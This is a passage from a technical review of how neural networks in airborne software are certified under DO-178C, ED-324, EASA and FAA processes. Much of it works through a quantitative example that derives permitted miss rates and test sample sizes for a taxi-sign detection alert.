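Publication of ED-324 has slipped. SAE's first ballot closed on 7 April 2025, and by August the committee was working through about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments from 1 August to mid-September. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication for June, but in June EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives its status on 2 October as "Draft", and EUROCAE's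 *WG-114* page showed the same status in late October, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The use cases meant to show developers how to apply the standard have also been delayed, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. An analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, has the same target date.

### Staying inside DO-178C at level D

Dmitriev and colleagues argue that developers of low-criticality systems need not wait for a new standard. They consider a neural network that does not change once in service, and rely on DO-178C's division of software requirements into high-level and low-level requirements.

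In this workflow, training takes place at system level, before the software process begins. Engineers write ordinary text requirements for what the network must do, and these serve as both system requirements and high-level software requirements. The software team then receives the trained network as low-level requirements, since the arithmetic is detailed enough to code from. The idea comes from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for software developed from models, which includes an example of system engineers handing a finished design model to programmers.

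This places every problem with the network among objectives that DO-178C does not impose at level D:

| What DO-178C asks for | Difficulty with a network | Applies at level D? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level requirements that trace to high-level ones | Nobody can trace the weights | No |
| Tests that cover the low-level requirements | Nobody can tell which learned behaviour a test exercises | No |
| Tests that cover the code's structure | One input can cover everything | No |
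| Tests that cover the high-level requirements | None, because engineers wrote them as text | Yes |

DO-178C allows developers to keep settings in a separate data file, but Dmitriev and colleagues reject this option for the weights. They consider it impossible to verify all the behaviour that a large network's weights produce, which developers would have to do if the weights were in such a file.

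The argument is a sound reading of DO-178C, but it depends on how little the standard requires at level D, and it does not make the network any easier to understand. At level C the low-level objectives also apply, and the workflow offers no way to meet them. Like the ARP6983 draft, the workflow leaves DO-178C unchanged only by moving training outside it. The draft adds objectives for the data and the training, whereas Dmitriev and colleagues rely on existing standards.

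Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, try to supply some of the missing evidence at level D. They score manual reviews and automated checks of the data, the model and its use, and combine the scores into a weighted total out of 100. A total below 60 counts as insufficient assurance. Their test case was a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air. The checks found that the network performed worse on noisy images, that records of lighting and weather were missing, and that the training data did not represent some vehicles seen in operation. These findings are useful, but a weighted total allows good paperwork to compensate for poor data, whereas a DO-178C applicant cannot make up for one unmet objective by doing better on another.

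Collins Aerospace has taken a level D network to the FAA. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function qualified for level D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the process. The company submitted a white paper covering three subjects:

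- the network's design and its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work;
- the training data, including how Collins collected them, and the training procedure;
- test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, the document the FAA uses to settle novel certification questions. It applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for types of equipment. Being only one part of a larger piece of software did not reduce the assurance required of the network.

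The agreement shows that the FAA will accept a neural network under existing processes, but the precedent is narrow. Because the network replaces a known algorithm, engineers can presumably compare its outputs with the algorithm's. No such reference exists for a network that recognises runways in camera images. The FAA's roadmap also lists efficient solutions to equations separately from image recognition and perception.

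### Two regulators, two routes

EASA wants general rules and guidance in place first. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a new set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The specifications respond to the European Union's AI Act and cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

The proposal applies to what EASA calls Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which works with them. These levels describe how much authority a system has and are separate from assurance levels A to E. EASA explains in *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article from Halldale, that safety impact is an additional criterion for adjusting assurance requirements, as it is for conventional systems.

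Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had yet to publish its responses and that a second proposal, which would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation, was still to come.

EASA's guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of the proposed rules. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 AI (in which people may be remote or absent). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA has said it will initially accept a much narrower range, limited to models trained offline by supervised learning, in constituents with no items at level A or B.

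EASA intends to use ED-324 if it meets certain conditions, such as covering both aircraft and air traffic systems and drawing on a wide range of industry practice. EASA's main worry was that the standard would arrive too late to support the rulemaking. That worry has proved reasonable, since the standard was still unpublished when the comment period on the first proposal ended.

The FAA works from individual projects towards general policy. It encourages companies to begin with low-criticality functions, settles the new questions in issue papers and expects to generalise from them later. It takes part in the joint committee but objects that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the model that actually flies. It wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them:

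- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones;
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain;
- its expected statistical error;
- the confidence that engineers can place in its output;
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

The objection has merit because a careful process does not guarantee an accurate model, and engineers can measure a model's errors directly. Yet test results are only as reliable as the test data, and judging those data means examining how the developers collected and labelled them. The FAA's own requirement for complete data depends on this evidence, and the committee describes its draft as performance-based. The two sides therefore differ mainly in emphasis, though the difference could still be expensive. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who write from the manufacturers' side, warn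 that applicants may have to certify the same system twice.

Little of the work on either regulator's timetable is publicly visible. The FAA planned to draft a policy statement and a policy memo on machine learning by the end of 2024, and to issue position papers on specific uses in early 2026. There is no public record that any of these appeared. On 28 September 2026 the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, but this does not rule out earlier publication.

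Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, under case-by-case conditions based on the concept papers. No public record shows that any were issued. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed guidance, a rule proposal and research among its recent AI work, but no approvals. For now, an applicant with a level C model must negotiate its own terms with each authority.

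## Turning a safety target into a requirement on a model

An applicant negotiating terms for a trained model must eventually state how often the model may be wrong. Conventional software sets no precedent because it has no failure probability of its own. EASA explains in Issue 02 of its concept paper that probability calculations usually include only failures of the hardware that runs the software and the unreliability of its input data.

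### Why a fixed model can have a failure probability

A model that stops learning before it enters service is as deterministic as any program, so if it gets an image wrong once, it will get that image wrong every time. The randomness comes from the inputs. A taxiing aeroplane encounters signs in sunshine, rain and dusk in certain proportions, so the share of images the model gets wrong settles to a long-run frequency.

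Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses this frequency as the model's probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ w(x) × P(x)

The sum covers every possible input x. P(x) is the probability that x occurs, and w(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum is therefore the total probability of the inputs the model gets wrong.

Suppose a network misses signs in 2% of daylight images and 30% of images taken at dusk. At an airport where 5% of the images come from dusk, its failure probability is

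0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.034

At a northern airport in winter, where the share is 40%, it is

0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.132

The network is identical in both places, but it fails almost four times as often at the second.

Engineers could write the same sum for a conventional program. They treat programs and models differently because developers aim to find and correct a program's errors, but accept from the start that some of a model's errors will remain. These remaining errors are often frequent enough that developers can count them using test data. Pai expects regulators to require a quantitative safety objective for a machine learning constituent (MLC) in addition to an assurance level.

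Under this definition, the team must know which conditions the operational design domain permits and how often each one occurs. The sum does not count failures on inputs from outside the domain, so other parts of the system must keep those inputs from reaching the model. The frequencies must also stay stable for as long as the probability is meant to apply. If an airline starts flying to darker airports, the failure probability changes even though the model is the same.

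### The emergency braking system

Pai demonstrates the method on an aircraft emergency braking system from the Technical University of Munich. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) presents the system's design and safety assessment. A forward-facing camera films the ground ahead during taxiing, and a neural network checks each image for No Entry signs. Conventional logic confirms a sign if it is detected in enough images. The system then alerts the crew and can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

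The pilots are still expected to see the signs themselves, so the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. The hazard assessment therefore classes both loss and malfunction of the alert as minor, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

In the original fault tree, Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as loss of the function. Pai corrects this by placing missing alerts under malfunction, alongside false alerts, because a system can be healthy and available and still miss a sign. The tree also departs from normal practice by including insufficient performance of the MLC as a basic event with its own probability.

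The original assessment allocated 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the system misses because of the network. Pai halves this figure, assuming that an aeroplane meets two No Entry signs per flight.

Pai describes the resulting 2 × 10⁻⁴ as a probability "per flight" and elsewhere as one per taxi operation, but the arithmetic makes it a probability per sign. The flight's budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ is split equally between two signs, and the next calculation covers one encounter with one sign. Pai's four-hour average flight matters only for converting between flights and flight hours. If 2 × 10⁻⁴ were the budget for a whole flight, the budget per sign would be 10⁻⁴, and the permitted miss rate per image would fall from 0.124 to about 0.111.

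### From the target to a miss rate per image

The system judges each sign from 12 images. Dmitriev and colleagues derived that number from a top taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. At 30 knots, the aeroplane travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while it brakes. This leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign, so the 12 images arrive at roughly ten per second.

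Pai's logic confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the binomial distribution gives

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are the misses. (The published formula has n − 1 as its last exponent, evidently a misprint for n − i, which reproduces Pai's results.)

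The probability of missing a sign reaches the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the probability to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. By this calculation, a system whose network misses the sign in one image out of ten would miss only one sign in 20,000.

Changing the threshold changes the permitted miss rate:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest permitted miss rate per image |
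|---|---|
| 5 | 0.172 |
| 6 | 0.124 |
| 7 | 0.083 |

Pai's range for these thresholds, 0.087 to 0.177, is slightly too high at both ends. Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution to choose a threshold of five and a miss rate of up to 0.19. By the binomial formula, that combination would miss 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the target.

Lowering the threshold makes false alarms more likely. If the network reported a nonexistent sign in one image out of ten, the probability of a false confirmation from 12 images would be 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ at a threshold of six and eight times that at a threshold of five. The system also has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a sign, because most stretches of taxiway have no sign. Pai leaves false alarms for later work and accepts that omitting them makes the present requirements too optimistic.

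Pai then translates the miss rate into measures that machine learning engineers use. For a yes-or-no answer, the failure probability equals the generalisation error, the model's expected error on inputs it has not seen. The network must therefore have a false negative rate of at most 0.1 on the test images, which is equivalent to a recall (the share of real signs it detects) of at least 0.9.

Pai also limits the share of misses within any set of 12 images to 0.187, which is the mean plus one standard deviation. This requirement is less successful, because a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would meet the main requirement but break this one in 11% of encounters, by missing three or more of the 12 images.

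### When successive images fail together

Images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If low sun hides a sign in one image, the sign will probably be hidden in the next. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and offers two arguments for using the binomial formula anyway.

The team uses the formula only to set the requirements. To verify them, it must use realistic image sequences that preserve the correlation between images, and must test the probability of missing a whole sign as well as the miss rate per image. This is sound because a direct test of whole signs doesn't depend on how the misses are distributed among the images.

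Pai also argues that requirements derived from random misses represent the tolerable worst case, because random misses lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. This does not follow, because a network's misses may cluster, in which case it can meet the requirement for single images and still miss far too many signs.

The beta-binomial distribution, a standard extension of the binomial, indicates how much this matters. It gives each sign its own miss rate, so some signs are harder than others, while the average stays at 0.1. The correlation is between any two images of the same sign.

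| Correlation between images | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 times |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 times |
| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 times |
| 0.5 | 7.3 × 10⁻² | 363 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 times |

A correlation of 0.01 removes nearly all of Pai's margin, and images taken within 1.2 seconds are likely to be far more correlated than that. To guarantee the target for any pattern of misses, the miss rate per image would have to be at most 7/12 of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is roughly a thousand times stricter than 0.124.

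The problem is easy to overlook in tests on single images. If one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image, those signs alone put the system at five times its target, yet they raise the average miss rate per image by only about 0.001. The requirement of 0.1 is therefore a useful design target for the network, but meeting it is poor evidence that the system meets its own target.

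### How much testing a target needs

A direct test presents the system with many different signs and counts how many it fails to confirm. If it confirms all of them, the number of signs n needed to support a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence follows from

(1 − 0.0002)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n ≈ 15,000. The 15,000 encounters must be independent, so a thousand recordings of the same sign on the same afternoon do not count as a thousand trials. If the system misses one sign, the number rises to about 23,700, and with two misses to about 31,500. A system four times better than the target would still miss at least one sign in 15,000 more than half the time, so developers should plan for the larger samples.

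Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are enough to estimate the miss rate per image to within 0.012 with 99.9% confidence. Pai chose 0.012 as half the gap between the requirement of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution and is therefore pessimistic. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would require about 6,800 images. If each independent image has to come from a different encounter, 26,393 images require more encounters than the direct test of whole signs, and they would still not measure bunching.

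The evidence quickly becomes impossible to obtain as failure conditions get more severe. The next table uses the same ratio between the objective and the budget per sign as the braking example. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 aeroplanes, each making four flights a day and encountering two signs per flight.

| Failure condition | Budget per sign | Permitted miss rate per image, if independent | Encounters needed without a miss | Time for the fleet to meet them |
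|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 | 15,000 | 19 days |
| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.061 | 1.5 million | 5 years |
| Hazardous | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.031 | 150 million | 500 years |
| Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.016 | 15 billion | 50,000 years |

The third column shows how misleading the independence assumption can be. The binomial formula implies that a network that detects signs in 98.4% of images would be good enough to prevent a catastrophic failure condition. No developer could check that claim by testing. Even the five-year figure for a major condition holds only if the model doesn't change during that time, because the FAA expects a new safety assurance effort for each updated version.

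Redundancy could reduce the burden in principle. The braking system has a single channel, the weakest kind of architecture according to Pai. Two independent networks with a failure probability of 0.014 each would together meet 2 × 10⁻⁴, and about 210 trials without a miss would support the figure for each. But EASA asks applicants who duplicate a function to check that the errors are uncorrelated. Two networks that learned from similar images may well both miss the same faded sign, and ruling that out by test would take about as many encounters as testing a single-channel system.

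### Failure modes that nobody can list

A failure modes and effects analysis needs a list of the ways a part can fail. A hydraulic valve, for example, can leak, jam open or jam shut.

The sign detector's list of wrong outputs is equally short. It can miss a sign or report one that isn't there. EASA asks for this kind of classification and for a means of detecting each failure. The causes are harder to list because a network's weights do not break the way a valve does. Engineers can guess at causes such as low sun, faded paint or a dirty lens, but the list is open-ended.

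Pai's failure probability avoids the problem because it counts wrong answers whatever their cause. But it is an average, so it can hide where the failures happen. Two networks might have the same average even though one's misses are spread across all airports and the other misses every image of one sign at one airport. The second network would give no protection at that sign to a crew that flies there daily.

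EASA therefore asks developers to look for regions of the operational design domain where errors are unusually high and to mitigate them, for example by changing the architecture or restricting where the system may operate. This search can reveal the problem sign only if the data include that airport. A condition that arises once in 10,000 encounters has a 22% chance of never appearing in a test of 15,000 encounters.

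Pai proposes treating failures on disturbed or abnormal inputs as a fault in the description of the domain. The team would add such inputs to the domain, estimate how often they occur and reserve part of the permitted error for them. This would bring robustness into the same calculation, but the team would still have to estimate the frequency of abnormalities nobody has thought of yet. In an FAA technical report, Paul, Prince and colleagues take a more qualitative approach. They assess an AI-assisted runway alignment system at several levels to identify failure conditions that stem from the nature of machine learning, and argue for the system's safety from explicit premises.

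### What EASA asks applicants to show

EASA sets no failure rate for models. It asks applicants to choose performance metrics that also indicate how reliable the AI/ML constituent is. Where the safety assessment is quantitative, the metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. Applicants should add a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data.

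One approach EASA suggests has nine steps, and the braking example follows much of it. The applicant describes the inputs and outputs, lists the failure modes, chooses metrics and thresholds, converts the metrics into probabilities and adjusts them for the generalisation gap. Next, the applicant analyses how post-processing, such as the six-out-of-12 rule, changes those probabilities. EASA notes that post-processing usually improves performance, though for the sign detector the size of the improvement depends almost entirely on the correlation between images. The applicant then studies the regions with high error and derives safety requirements.

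EASA wants applicants to set thresholds in advance, record operational data once the aircraft is in service, and check that the design assumptions still hold, including those about the operational design domain. These checks should detect changes such as an airline's move to darker airports.

Pai fairly criticizes EASA for not explaining how to derive a valid requirement on a model from an allocated safety objective, which metrics to choose, or what values are acceptable. Two of EASA's nine steps tell the applicant to identify how metrics translate into a probability of failure, which is the problem that needs solving. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. It also cautions that the errors in question are averages.

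Pai's method fills part of this gap for a single-channel system with a yes-or-no output, and the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee has drawn on elements of it. Pai has not yet extended it to models that choose among several classes or output a number. For example, a landing aid that estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline is almost never exactly right, so its developers would first have to decide how many metres of error count as a failure.
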